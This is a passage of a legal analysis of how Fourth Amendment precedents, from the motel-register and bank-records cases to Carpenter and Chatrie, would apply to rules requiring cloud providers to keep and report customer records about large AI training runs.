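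Motel owners challenged the inspections, and in June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a business must normally be offered precompliance review, meaning a chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker without first being penalized for refusing. Los Angeles offered no such review, and the police could immediately arrest an owner who refused. The Court had raised a similar objection in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), in which a San Francisco tenant could test a housing inspector's authority only by refusing him entry and risking a criminal conviction.

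*Patel* requires little of the government. A hearing is required only if the owner objects, which Sotomayor expected to be rare. An administrative subpoena would be enough, because the owner could ask a judge to quash it before handing anything over. The neutral decision-maker could even be an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes inside an agency. If the police suspected that an owner would tamper with the register, an officer could guard it until the hearing.

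The Court left in place the duty to keep the register, because the motel owners had not challenged it. The Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015) reported that the city attorney, Mike Feuer, called the decision a "narrow ruling" that preserved most of the law. The police could also still read a register with the owner's consent, with a warrant or in an emergency. By analogy, *Patel* poses little threat to a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies as long as the files stay with the provider. The problem would arise if an official asked to see a file and the provider had no safe way to refuse.

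A provider might not have to wait for that request, because the majority confirmed that a business can bring a facial challenge under the Fourth Amendment to an inspection power. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the Los Angeles ordinance had some lawful uses, for example when an officer already had a warrant. The majority replied that those searches wouldn't depend on the ordinance.

### Whether cloud computing is closely regulated

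Los Angeles had a fallback argument. In a few "closely regulated" industries, officials can inspect a business without a warrant or a prior hearing, on the theory that anyone who enters such a trade expects inspections. The leading case is *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers visited a Brooklyn junkyard that took cars apart and asked for its license and its list of vehicles. The owner had neither, so they searched the yard and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspections of this kind:

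- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry
- inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work
- the statute limits who can inspect, when and what, so that it can stand in for a warrant.

Sotomayor read the exception narrowly. In 45 years the Court had applied it to only four industries: liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards. She found that running a hotel, unlike those businesses, posed no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare." Hotels needed licenses and had to meet sanitary standards, but so did many other businesses, and she did not want the exception to cover nearly all of them. She added that the Los Angeles scheme would have failed even if hotels had qualified, because surprise inspections weren't necessary and the ordinance put no real limit on how often officers could return.

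Justice Antonin Scalia thought this list of four was misleading because lower courts had found many more industries closely regulated, including pharmacies, nursing homes, barbershops and rabbit dealers. Little concluded in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that the majority appeared to be restricting the earlier doctrine, and a lawyer for a cloud company would certainly argue the same.

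Cloud computing would probably not qualify today. Federal law doesn't license cloud companies in general or send inspectors to them, and most of the rules they follow, on tax, privacy and exports, also apply to many other businesses. The November 2026 export rule affects only data centers serving certain foreign-owned customers. Most customers rent cloud servers for things like websites and payroll, which are no more dangerous than running a hotel.

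The government could make a stronger argument by defining the industry more narrowly, as data centers able to train the largest AI models, and claiming that these pose the kind of risk that guns and mines do. The industry's newness wouldn't necessarily matter. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court remarked that a rule based only on the age of the regulation would be absurd, because it would exempt emerging industries such as nuclear power. If Congress licensed frontier data centers and set up regular inspections, a court might well accept the comparison.

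Even then, the government would have to show that it needs to arrive unannounced. A junkyard can get rid of stolen parts in an afternoon, so a warning could defeat the inspection. But a training run of 10^26 operations occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months and leaves extensive billing records. An order to preserve those records would usually work as well as a surprise visit.

### Every booking, every month

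Nobody visits a company to collect a periodic report, which makes it look less intrusive than the hotel inspections. But a report can also cover far more people than an officer leafing through a register would ever look up. New York City's ordinance, passed in 2018, was aimed at illegal short-term rentals. State law barred most apartment rentals of under 30 days unless a permanent resident stayed on the premises, and the city wanted the booking companies' data to find violations. For every short-term rental, each company had to report monthly:

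- the full address of the rental
- the host's name, home address, phone number and email address
- the web address and identifying number of the listing
- whether the guest had rented the whole home or part of it
- the number of days rented
- the company's fees
- the rent it had passed on to the host, with the host's account name and an account number or anonymized identifier.

The data would go to the Office of Special Enforcement, part of the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice. The ordinance did not restrict how the office used the data or which other authorities could receive it. In 2016 the demand would have covered more than 700,000 Airbnb bookings. The company could be fined $1,500 for a missing or inaccurate record, or its fees from that listing for the previous year if they were higher. Engelmayer calculated that under the city's first reading of the ordinance, Airbnb would have owed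 over $1 billion for refusing to report in 2016. The city then adopted a milder reading, but Goldman noted in *Fourth Amendment Limits NYC’s Demands for Airbnb Customer Records* that this still left possible fines of $360 million, based on 2015 activity.

Engelmayer found in the city's favor that no official would enter the companies' offices, and that the ordinance listed the required data precisely, so officials could not single out a company they disliked. But he called the scale "breathtaking". Each month the city would get what amounted to a copy of each company's New York customer database, with no end date and no reason to suspect most of the hosts. He compared the ordinance to an identical subpoena sent to every company every month forever. If New York could do this, he suggested, a city could also demand all patient records to look for billing fraud, or every credit card charge at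 a restaurant to catch tax evaders.

The 1974 bank case is the obvious precedent for the city, but the bank report covered only unusually large cash transactions, so customers could expect to make ordinary payments without a report to the Treasury. New York required a report to the city on every short-term booking through Airbnb, so somebody who legally rented out a flat for one weekend would be in the same file as the owner of an illegal hotel.

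The city said that the data would make enforcement faster. Engelmayer wasn't persuaded, partly because the city had sent only 15 targeted subpoenas to Airbnb and its competitor HomeAway. The city had eventually obtained what it wanted from Airbnb, usually after negotiation. He also found that companies had no way to object before a monthly deadline. The city replied that the lawsuit itself gave them that chance. He rejected this argument because a company might have a good objection to a particular month's demand that a facial challenge wouldn't settle.

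On January 3, 2019, Engelmayer issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the ordinance from taking effect that February. The ruling rests on a finding that the companies would probably win, and the case never reached a final judgment. Justia's copy of the docket shows that the court paused the case in February 2020 and left the injunction in place. That June, the city agreed to revise the ordinance in a settlement, according to Law360's *Airbnb, Inc. v. The City of New York*.

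### A smaller report fails in New Orleans

New Orleans asked for less information in a 2024 ordinance, which required booking companies to report each month, for every rental they had booked, the web link, dates, number of bookings, rent, taxes and fees, and a code proving that the city had approved the rental. The report left out hosts' names and home addresses, which the city could get by subpoena. Judge Jay Zainey of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana still struck down most of the monthly reporting requirement in *Bodin v. City of New Orleans* (2025).

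The hosts who had joined the suit lost on this claim because the only item specific to them was the web link, which anyone could look up. But Airbnb had a reasonable expectation of privacy in its unpublished business data, even though it needed a city permit to operate. Zainey accepted that the report was less worrying than the hotel inspections in *Patel*, because it had a fixed form and police officers could not harass the company with repeated visits. But it was still an administrative search, and Airbnb had no way to contest it before handing over the data.

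New Orleans offered notice and a hearing only after accusing a company of failing to comply, which Zainey held was too late. He upheld the subpoena power because Airbnb could ask a court to quash a subpoena before complying. So the city can demand hosts' names and addresses, but can't automatically collect the number of nights each home was booked, which is less sensitive. This follows from *Patel*, where the chance to object mattered more than the contents of the register, though it seems an odd way to protect privacy.

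The City of New Orleans (2025) described its loss as "one small portion of a single claim" and welcomed the rest of the decision. Airbnb and the hosts appealed the claims they had lost. Graves (2026) rejected their appeal on August 5, 2026, writing for a Fifth Circuit panel in *Bodin v. New Orleans City*. He begins by stating that the court upholds both challenged ordinances, but the ruling does not restore the monthly report. The city had not appealed the reporting ruling, so the panel did not review it. Zainey's decision still binds New Orleans, but no appeals court has endorsed his reasoning.

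That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the bank case, which Zainey didn't discuss. Banks had no special hearing before they filed a cash report, and nobody gets one before filing a tax return. If *Patel* required a hearing procedure for every compulsory report, much ordinary federal reporting would be invalid. More plausibly, the bank case covers short reports on unusual events, while *Patel* covers demands for the files a company keeps about its business in general. New York's ordinance clearly falls under *Patel*. The New Orleans report is a closer case because it covered every booking but revealed much less about each host, and another judge could reasonably have upheld it.

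### Why the scooter case came out differently

The best recent precedent for a government that wants bulk data is *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022). Los Angeles required scooter-rental companies, as a condition of their permits, to send the city location data for every scooter, including each trip's start, end and route. The data didn't name riders, but Justin Sanchez, who used the scooters, argued that the city could often identify them from trips that began at a home and ended at a workplace.

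The Ninth Circuit ruled against Sanchez. It held that riders had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the trip data because they knew the company tracked its scooters and had chosen to share their location with it. The court also thought a few short scooter rides revealed far less than the continuous phone-location records in *Carpenter*. Because it found no search of Sanchez, it did not have to decide whether collecting everyone's trips was reasonable.

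A rider brought *Sanchez*, and the court did not consider the scooter companies' own rights. The case is therefore good evidence that cloud customers may struggle to challenge bulk reporting, but weak evidence of how a challenge by Amazon or Google would fare. The two kinds of challenge had different outcomes in the New Orleans ruling, where the hosts lost and Airbnb won over the same monthly report.

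### Where a compute report becomes a bulk demand

The table applies these cases, by analogy, to five possible duties on a cloud provider.

| Duty on the provider | Closest case | Likely result if the provider sues |
|---|---|---|
| Report a customer's training run above 10^26 operations | Bank cash report | Probably valid |
| Keep customer files and produce particular ones under subpoena | *Patel*, and the New Orleans subpoena power | Probably valid |
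| Show any customer's file to an official on request, with fines for refusal | Los Angeles hotel inspections | Invalid without a chance to object first |
| Send monthly usage figures for every account, without names | New Orleans monthly report | Doubtful without a chance to object first |
| Send a copy of every customer's file each month | New York monthly report | Probably invalid even with a chance to object |

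A report can be required repeatedly without being a bulk demand. The quarterly notices that Commerce proposed would have come only from the few companies at or near the compute threshold. The New York ordinance, by contrast, covered everybody, whatever they had done. A compute rule would be closer to that ordinance if it required reports on all accounts so that officials could look for large runs themselves.

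The government has a better justification for bulk collection here than New York had. If a neighbor complains about an illegal hotel, the city can subpoena records on that building. Few people outside a data center can see a training run, so officials may not know which customer to ask about. Runs split across providers are even harder to find, because only someone with every provider's data could add up the pieces.

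But a report on large runs solves most of the first problem without collecting other customers' records. For split runs, the rule could require providers to add up usage by customers under common ownership and report accounts above a lower figure, such as a tenth of the threshold. This would miss some evasion, but it would be much easier to defend than sending the government the records of every online shop that rents a server, and a court would want to know why the government hadn't tried it.

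The government also can't justify a demand for bulk data by arguing that copying is now easy. A cloud company could probably automate a monthly upload of its whole customer database. But Engelmayer pointed out that the burden of copying would have ruled out such a demand before electronic storage, and he refused to treat easier copying as permission.

### Writing the objection into the rule

Commerce's 2024 proposal gave developers no procedure for disputing a question. Under the Defense Production Act, willfully failing to provide required information is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. A company that thought a question went too far could have complained informally, sued, or refused to answer and risked prosecution. Engelmayer's answer to New York suggests that being able to sue over the whole rule does not adequately replace a hearing on a particular demand.

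Three additions would fix most of this. The rule should give the company a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, to object to all or part of a demand. It should name a reviewer who didn't write the questions and can narrow them, such as an administrative law judge or a federal district judge. And it should suspend all penalties until the reviewer has ruled and the company has had a few days to comply. New Orleans had a hearing procedure but lost because the hearing came after the accusation, so the rule should let the company object before it is accused of a violation.

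To protect the government while an objection is pending, the company should have to preserve the disputed records and answer uncontested questions by the original deadline. The reviewer should have a deadline too, because a training run could finish during a long dispute. In an emergency, such as an attack in progress on a data center, officials could act before the review, as police can with a hotel register.

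Most objections would fail, because the reviewer would apply something close to the lenient *Morton Salt* test, but the review would still be useful. Airbnb objected to many of New York's subpoenas, and the two sides usually reached a compromise. A cloud company might persuade Commerce to accept monthly totals instead of a log of every login.

A drafter has to limit the data as well as provide a hearing, because a hearing alone would not make it lawful to demand every customer's file. Engelmayer said that New York's ordinance would probably fail even if his own court's review counted as the missing hearing, because the city hadn't justified taking so much data.

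The provider can also hand over a customer's file without objecting, in which case its right to object does not protect the customer. Sotomayor noted that hotel owners remain free to show the police their registers, and many do. A cloud company that sells to the government or needs export licenses has good reasons to cooperate, as would one seeking an exemption under Commerce's customer-identification proposal.

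## Finding out which customers can object to access

Customers usually have no constitutional right to stop a cloud provider from handing over their files. This follows from two Supreme Court decisions about bank records. In 1974 the Court let the government require banks to keep records on their customers, partly because officials could see the records only through legal process. In 1976 it held that a customer had no Fourth Amendment interest on which to base a challenge to that process.

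### Records the government couldn't simply read

The Bank Secrecy Act, which created the $10,000 cash report, also made banks keep records. Some larger banks had stopped photocopying their customers' checks, and federal investigators wanted the copies. Under the Treasury's regulations, banks had to:

- record the identity and taxpayer number of anyone with a financial interest in a new account
- keep the documents showing who could sign for the account
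- microfilm most checks of more than $100 drawn on the bank
- copy records of most loans above $5,000, and of instructions to send more than $10,000 abroad.

The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that any depositor could challenge these rules in court, because hardly any bank customer could avoid them. The challengers argued that a bank microfilming checks on the Treasury's orders was acting as a government agent and seizing its customers' papers.

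Justice Rehnquist rejected this argument. The records concerned transactions to which the bank was a party, and many banks had kept them voluntarily before the law required it. More importantly, the rules gave the government no access. Under both Congress's committee reports and the Treasury's regulations, officials would need "existing legal process", such as a subpoena or summons. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore held that keeping the records did not by itself violate depositors' Fourth Amendment rights.

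Depositors who objected to officials obtaining the records would have to wait for a subpoena. The ACLU replied that a bank could comply with a subpoena without telling it, and that banks often let investigators look at records informally. Rehnquist expressed no opinion on whether the Constitution required notice, since nobody had yet asked for the ACLU's records.

Justice Marshall saw no point in making customers wait to object. The government conceded that banks had let officials inspect records without a summons, and a senior Justice Department lawyer had told a Senate subcommittee in 1972 that the FBI got access this way fairly often. Marshall thought the seizure took place when the law forced a bank to copy a check, and that a later subpoena merely moved the copy from the bank to the government. He also saw a hint in the majority opinion that customers would have no claim at that later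 stage either, and he called it a "hollow charade" to treat their claims as premature until they were too late.

### Mitch Miller's bank accounts

Marshall's prediction came true about two years later, in a case that began in December 1972, when a deputy sheriff in Georgia stopped a truck carrying distillery equipment. Three weeks later a warehouse rented to Mitch Miller caught fire, and firefighters and sheriff's officials found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey inside. Federal agents then took the presidents of two banks grand jury subpoenas for all records of Miller's accounts since October 1. A court clerk had issued the forms blank, and the US attorney's office had filled them in.

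Neither bank told Miller that investigators had sought his records. One showed an agent its microfilm and copied a deposit slip and one or two checks. The other copied all of Miller's checks and deposit slips for the period, along with two financial statements and three monthly statements. The records gave investigators one or two leads, and prosecutors used the checks at trial as evidence that Miller had rented the truck and bought radio equipment, sheet metal and pipe.

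Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective because a prosecutor had issued them instead of a court, and because they called for the records on a day when the grand jury wasn't sitting. The appeals court agreed, reasoning that the government could not make banks copy all their customers' checks and then use defective subpoenas to collect the copies.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1976), seven justices voted to reverse. Justice Powell, who had worried in 1974 about extending the cash reports, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that Miller neither owned nor possessed the documents, which were the banks' own business records. He also found that Miller had no legitimate expectation of privacy in the original checks, because checks are instruments for use in commerce, not confidential messages, and Miller had voluntarily given the information to the banks, whose employees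 saw it in their ordinary work. Under Powell's reasoning, a depositor takes the risk that the bank will pass the information on to the government, even if he expected the bank to use it only for banking.

Powell held that the banks' legal duty to keep the records made no difference. An ordinary subpoena counted as "existing legal process", so officials didn't need a warrant. The Court never decided whether these subpoenas were valid, because Miller had no Fourth Amendment right that a defective subpoena could violate. The banks might have contested them but hadn't. Powell's footnote on the lack of notice to Miller called it "without legal consequences here, however unattractive it may be".

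Justice Brennan dissented, relying on *Burrows v. Superior Court* (1974), in which the California Supreme Court held that police conducted an illegal search under the state constitution when they got a man's bank statements just by asking the bank. The court reasoned that people can't take part in modern economic life without a bank account, so they don't really choose to share their affairs with a bank. Brennan agreed and would also have required notice to the customer. Marshall also dissented, writing that the Court had, "not surprisingly", now found the customer's claim too late.

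*Burrows* could still help a customer if California adopted a customer-records rule like the one in its vetoed bill SB 1047. The customer could cite *Burrows* against a state official who had informally asked a cloud provider for the customer's file, but not against the Commerce Department or the FBI, which the state constitution doesn't restrain.

### What the two decisions mean for cloud files

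In 1974 the Supreme Court relied on legal process to protect bank customers, but its 1976 decision in *Miller* left them unable to contest that process. After *Miller*, only the bank could challenge a subpoena under the Fourth Amendment before the government got the records. Miller's own banks had cooperated at once. A cloud customer would likewise depend on whether its provider chose to use the provider's own right to object.

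By analogy, a KYC rule for cloud companies would probably survive a customer's challenge as long as the files stayed with the provider and officials needed at least a subpoena to get them. A drafter should write that condition into the rule, as the Treasury did. In 2024 Commerce said only that it wanted to make law enforcement "requests" easier, and a request could be as informal as a phone call. If a rule let officials browse the files at will, the government could no longer rely on the main reason the Court gave for upholding the bank rule. But even a well-drafted condition would do little for a customer whose records were subpoenaed, since the customer couldn't challenge the subpoena under the Fourth Amendment and might not know about it.

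A cloud customer could try to distinguish *Miller* by arguing that it didn't share its information voluntarily. Miller gave his bank deposit slips because he wanted to deposit money, whereas a customer might give a cloud provider its owners' home addresses and passport numbers only because a federal rule requires it. The provider might also have no business use for that information.

This argument is reasonable, but *Miller* makes it hard to win. The bank rules also required customers to supply taxpayer numbers, and Powell held that the legal duty to keep records did not change the result. He added that customers would have no claim even if the banks had acted purely as government agents. A court could treat that remark as a nonbinding aside, because the Supreme Court had already rejected the idea that the banks were only agents. To accept the argument, it would still have to explain why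 identity details deserve more protection than canceled checks, which can reveal much more about a person.

In a footnote, Powell suggested another possible ground for objecting. He stressed that the agents had used narrow subpoenas and contrasted these with a wide-ranging inquiry into people's personal affairs at officials' own discretion. A demand for every file a cloud company holds would look more like that inquiry. But he didn't explain how a customer with no protected interest in the records could challenge such an inquiry.

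The Court extended the same reasoning to automated systems three years later. Police investigating threatening calls to a robbery victim had asked the phone company, without a warrant, to record the numbers dialed from Michael Lee Smith's home. Justice Blackmun's opinion in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) held that this was not a search, because Smith had conveyed the numbers to the company's equipment and the recording device captured no conversation. Smith objected that the company didn't normally keep a record of local calls. Blackmun replied that the company was free to record them, and that Fourth Amendment rights shouldn't depend on a company's billing practices. A cloud customer would therefore gain little by proving that its provider never logged some detail until a KYC rule required it. Marshall, dissenting again, argued that people don't meaningfully accept a risk they have no practical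 way to avoid. He warned that, on the majority's reasoning, officials could remove people's privacy just by announcing that they would monitor them. A KYC rule comes uncomfortably close to this when it tells cloud customers that providers will keep files for the government's use.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) points out that, on a broad reading of these decisions, the Fourth Amendment does not protect a vast amount of digital information, because customers share it with technology companies simply by using their products. Shortly afterward, the U.S. Supreme Court protected phone-location records in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), as it had in *Carpenter*. But the law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that the *Chatrie* majority saw "a world of difference" between those records and the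 checks in *Miller*. *Miller* therefore still governs ordinary account files.

### One demand for 14,355 accounts

The *Miller* subpoenas concerned one man, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has since obtained records on thousands of people with a single demand. In 2016 it sent the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase a "John Doe" summons, which seeks records on taxpayers whose names the agency doesn't know. The IRS asked for user profiles, know-your-customer files, transaction logs and correspondence for every US customer who had made a digital currency transaction between 2013 and 2015.

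After Coinbase refused to comply with the summons, the IRS narrowed its demand to customers who had bought, sold, sent or received at least $20,000 worth of digital currency in any one year, counting each type of transaction separately. That left 14,355 accounts. Coinbase still objected, and in 2017 a federal court in California enforced only part of the summons. The IRS got names, birth dates, addresses, taxpayer numbers, transaction records and account statements, but the court refused to make Coinbase hand over the KYC files and the correspondence.

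One of the customers was James Harper, who had deposited Bitcoin earned mainly from consulting. In 2019 the IRS wrote to him that he might not have reported his transactions properly. Harper said that he had, and sued to make the agency return or destroy his records. Judge Lipez (2024) ruled against him in *Harper v. Werfel*, writing for a panel of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England.

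Like the challengers in *Carman v. Yellen*, Harper argued that a customer's name could expose their other payments on the public ledger. Lipez accepted this but thought the information was still financial and much closer to Miller's checks than to a record of a person's movements. Harper had also chosen to use an exchange when he could have traded directly with other people.

The IRS's request for records on thousands of other people didn't strengthen Harper's own expectation of privacy either. Lipez explained that the rule against fishing expeditions concerns whether a search is reasonable, and a court reaches that question only if the person suing has a protected interest. Under this reasoning, an agency could demand cloud account records on every customer above a certain level of usage, and no single customer could use the Fourth Amendment to challenge the demand as too broad, though the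 provider still could.

Harper also argued, based on Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in *Carpenter*, that the records were his property and Coinbase was merely looking after them. Lipez replied that Harper had identified no law that made them his property, and that Coinbase seemed to have produced most of them. At oral argument, Harper's lawyer pointed to phrases such as "your account information" in the terms of service. That argument came too late, and Lipez saw an obvious difference between information about a customer and a company's records of it.

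A large AI developer might have a stronger objection to access if it negotiated a contract that says it owns the records of its computing use. A court might not accept this, because the provider would still create the records and need them for billing.

Harper's due process claim also failed. The Supreme Court had already held, in *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien, Inc.* (1984), that an agency doesn't have to tell the target of an investigation when it subpoenas someone else's records. The Internal Revenue Service's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2025) opposed Supreme Court review, and the justices declined to hear the case in June 2025.

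Coinbase's customers got some protection, but none of it came from their own constitutional rights. Coinbase resisted the summons for months, and the summons was narrowed twice. A federal tax statute also required the IRS to show a court, before issuing the summons, that it had a reasonable basis for suspecting that members of the customer group had broken the tax laws, and that it couldn't readily get the information elsewhere. A compute rule might not include this step. Because the IRS never received the KYC files, the First Circuit didn't have to decide whether customers have any claim to privacy in them.

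### Foreign customers, and the Americans checked to find them

Customers abroad face another obstacle. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), US drug agents working with Mexican police searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant while he was in custody in California. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't apply. It protects "the people", which Chief Justice Rehnquist read as those who belong to the national community or have developed a sufficient connection with the United States.

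A US cloud company usually keeps its customer records in the United States, unlike the houses in Mexico. But in *United States v. Mohamud* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that officials needed no warrant to intercept a foreigner's emails inside the United States, because the target was abroad. A foreign company that rents American chips from overseas would therefore generally have no Fourth Amendment objection to the government obtaining its provider's files, whatever they contained.

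This helps a government that wants to monitor foreign cloud users, as Commerce did in 2024. Commerce's draft treated anyone located in the United States as a US person, so it wouldn't have counted a Brazilian student living in Boston as foreign. That student probably has Fourth Amendment rights too, having come to the country voluntarily and built a life there. In this respect, the draft's definition of a US person matched the group protected by the Fourth Amendment quite closely.

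The export rule of November 2026 doesn't follow that line, because a data center's license duty can depend on where a customer's ultimate parent company is. A subsidiary incorporated in Delaware is a separate legal entity with constitutional rights, even if its parent is in Beijing, so officials investigating it can't assume that *Verdugo-Urquidez* applies.

The Americans a provider has to check while looking for foreign customers pose a bigger difficulty. If one of them signs up to host a small website, the provider might keep her proof of identity on file for years. The government couldn't answer her Fourth Amendment objection by saying it was looking for foreigners.

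For ordinary account records, though, the government wouldn't need to know whether a customer is American, because an American's claim also fails under *Miller*. Nationality matters more for information that *Miller* doesn't cover. If officials wanted the code and data that customers store in the cloud, an American could probably insist on a warrant, while a foreign company abroad would have to rely on federal statutes.

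A rule could protect Americans better by limiting what the provider keeps. The provider could check an American's identity document, record the date and result, and delete its copy so that officials couldn't subpoena it later. Deleting the copy would make it harder to investigate someone who had used a forged passport, but that seems a small loss for a rule meant to identify large foreign users.

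### Corporate customers

Anyone buying enough compute to train a leading AI model is almost certainly a company. Companies have Fourth Amendment rights but can't claim as much privacy as individuals, as Justice Jackson observed in *Morton Salt*. The Court repeated his remark that companies have no "unqualified right to conduct their affairs in secret" when it upheld the bank reports.

Companies have Fourth Amendment rights, but those rights have limits. In *G.M. Leasing Corp. v. United States* (1977), IRS agents trying to collect a man's unpaid taxes entered the office of a company connected with him, without a warrant, and took its books. The Supreme Court held that the entry violated the Fourth Amendment. It also remarked that a business may open itself to intrusions that would be unacceptable in a purely private setting.

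In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), Dow had refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency inspect power plants at one of its sites, so the agency hired a photographer to photograph the site from the air. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this wasn't a search, partly because owners of commercial property can expect less privacy than people at home, but it accepted that Dow could expect privacy inside its buildings.

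A cloud customer's account file is even less like a company's private premises, because another business holds it and helped create it. A corporate customer would need to persuade a court to make an exception to *Miller*, and its corporate status would count against it. The phone-location cases protect people partly because a record of their movements can reveal their family life, politics and religion. A record of how many chips an AI company rented in March might reveal business plans that would be useful to a competitor, but it doesn't reveal those kinds of personal details.

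The file could also contain personal details about the people behind the company, such as its owners' birth dates and home addresses. They have a stronger interest in privacy than the company does. But the company would normally have given the provider those details on their behalf, and courts could well treat that as another voluntary disclosure.

Some organizations may have a better argument under the First Amendment right to freedom of association. In the 1974 case, the ACLU feared that officials could use its bank records to identify its members and donors. The U.S. Supreme Court called the ACLU's challenge premature but recognized that such groups can sometimes resist forced disclosure of their membership. *Miller* didn't rule out this argument, because Miller had made no First Amendment claim. The argument might help a political group whose cloud account listed its supporters, but it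 would rarely help an AI laboratory, whose account file mostly records its purchases.

A company's ability to object depends largely on who owns the computers. A developer that trains a model in its own data center keeps the usage records itself, so officials have to demand them from the developer. The developer can then argue that the demand is vague, irrelevant or excessive, and ask for a ruling before it complies. A developer that rents the same number of chips has no such chance under the Fourth Amendment if officials demand the records from its cloud provider. The largest AI companies are more likely to own their data centers, so smaller developers are more exposed when the government relies on cloud records.

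## Sorting cloud records after Carpenter and Chatrie

Under *Miller*, cloud customers can't raise a Fourth Amendment objection when officials obtain their ordinary account files, but that rule doesn't cover everything a provider holds. In *Carpenter* (2018) and *Chatrie* (2026), the Supreme Court let people claim Fourth Amendment protection for phone location records that a company had collected about them. A cloud customer who wants the same protection has to show that its records are more like a map of someone's movements than like a bank's copies of checks.

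### Timothy Carpenter's phone

Whenever a phone connects to a cell tower, the wireless carrier logs the time and the tower. Police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies got court orders for a suspect's logs on less evidence than a warrant requires. One carrier turned over 127 days of records on the suspect, Timothy Carpenter, averaging 101 locations a day. The order to a second carrier covered seven days. The logs put Carpenter near the robberies when they happened.

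In *Carpenter*, the U.S. Supreme Court held five to four that the police had conducted a search by obtaining the logs and should have had a warrant. The Court found the logs unusually revealing because people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Carriers also kept logs on everyone, so officers could choose a suspect first and then reconstruct his past movements at almost no cost. Phones generate the logs automatically, and people can hardly get by without a phone, so the Court didn't accept that Carpenter had shared his movements with the carrier the way Miller had shared his checks with a bank.

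The Court called its decision narrow. The law professor Daniel Solove reproduces the key paragraph in a November 2026 article, *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* The justices left *Smith* and *Miller* in place and took no position on other business records that might incidentally reveal location, or on collection techniques "involving foreign affairs or national security". Commerce justified its 2024 proposals partly on national security grounds, so a government lawyer defending a compute rule would cite that national security language. But the language leaves the question open and doesn't exempt such techniques.

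### Two hours near a credit union

On May 20, 2019, a man who seemed to be talking on a phone walked up to a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and robbed it of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were inside a set boundary at a set time. This warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 meters and was directed to Google, whose Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes and could place it within 20 meters.

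Google first sent anonymous data on 19 users who had been inside the circle during a one-hour period. Officers picked nine of them, and Google sent two hours of their location data, including movements outside the circle. Officers then picked three of the nine, and Google gave their names, including Okello Chatrie's.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in Chatrie that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

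The government argued mainly that two hours of data was too little to trigger Fourth Amendment protection. Kagan answered that two hours is enough to show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. More fundamentally, she wrote, the protection doesn't depend on "the quality or quantity of information" that officials obtain. An officer who cracks open a front door and sees only a rug has still searched the house. She added that a short time window matters little when officials can choose it afterwards from a database of everyone's movements.

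Kagan's point about quantity applies only to a kind of record that the Fourth Amendment already protects, so it does not establish that a single figure about a cloud customer's computing is protected. To decide whether location data was that kind of record, she went back to *Carpenter* and considered how revealing the data was and whether the user had really shared it.

On sharing, the government pointed out that Location History was optional and that only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. Kagan replied that Google had prompted people repeatedly to do so and had warned Android users that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without it. The prompt didn't explain how often Google would record their location or that the government might get the data. She added that almost everything people do on a phone, including sending an email, requires some kind of opt-in, and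 she refused to treat people as giving up their privacy by using their phones in ordinary ways.

Kagan also compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. People consulted and edited their Location History like a journal, whereas hardly anyone looks at a carrier's tower logs. The comparison to emails and documents is the most useful part of the opinion for a cloud customer, but the case wasn't about those records, so a later court could treat the remark as nonbinding.

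The majority distinguished *Miller* and *Smith* without overruling them, and commentators disagree about how far either case still applies. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* argues that the Court has discarded the third-party doctrine for a wide range of digital services. NACDL, the criminal defense lawyers' association, says in an advisory that the Court seemed to give the doctrine a "quiet burial", but that phrase comes from a skeptical question in Gorsuch's separate opinion. Solove thinks courts may now confine the two older cases to their facts. John Wrench of the Institute for Justice argues, in an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Wrench on Chatrie and the Roberts Court’s New Katz* (2026), that older privacy precedents extend to new settings only if their reasoning still fits.

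These predictions may prove right. But Kagan would not have needed to distinguish *Miller* if it were no longer good law, and lower courts must follow it until the Supreme Court overrules it.

### Gorsuch's property theory and the dissents

Gorsuch would abandon both the expectation-of-privacy test and the third-party doctrine. He would instead ask whether the government searched a person's "papers" or "effects", and he understood "effects" to mean almost any personal property. Chatrie's agreement with Google called the data "your" information. Chatrie could review, edit, export or delete it, and Google promised to guard it against unauthorized access. Gorsuch thought these rights were enough to make the data Chatrie's property, just as a car still belongs to a driver who hands the keys to a valet. He also cited laws in Virginia, Texas and Georgia that treat computer data as property.

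Justice Alito, dissenting, thought Chatrie did not own what Google gave the police. Google had used Chatrie's Location History file to produce a spreadsheet of where people had been, without handing over the file itself, and Alito reasoned that nobody owns facts about their own movements. He would have applied *Miller*, because Chatrie had chosen to use the service and Google used the data for its own business.

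Alito also warned that the majority had left no clear line between protected and unprotected records. He asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo transaction log. In his view, the third-party doctrine clearly covers all of these, yet they can be as revealing as location data. He feared that the warrant requirement would spread to every kind of digital surveillance. No other justice joined that part of his dissent. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part arguing that the Court shouldn't have decided the case.

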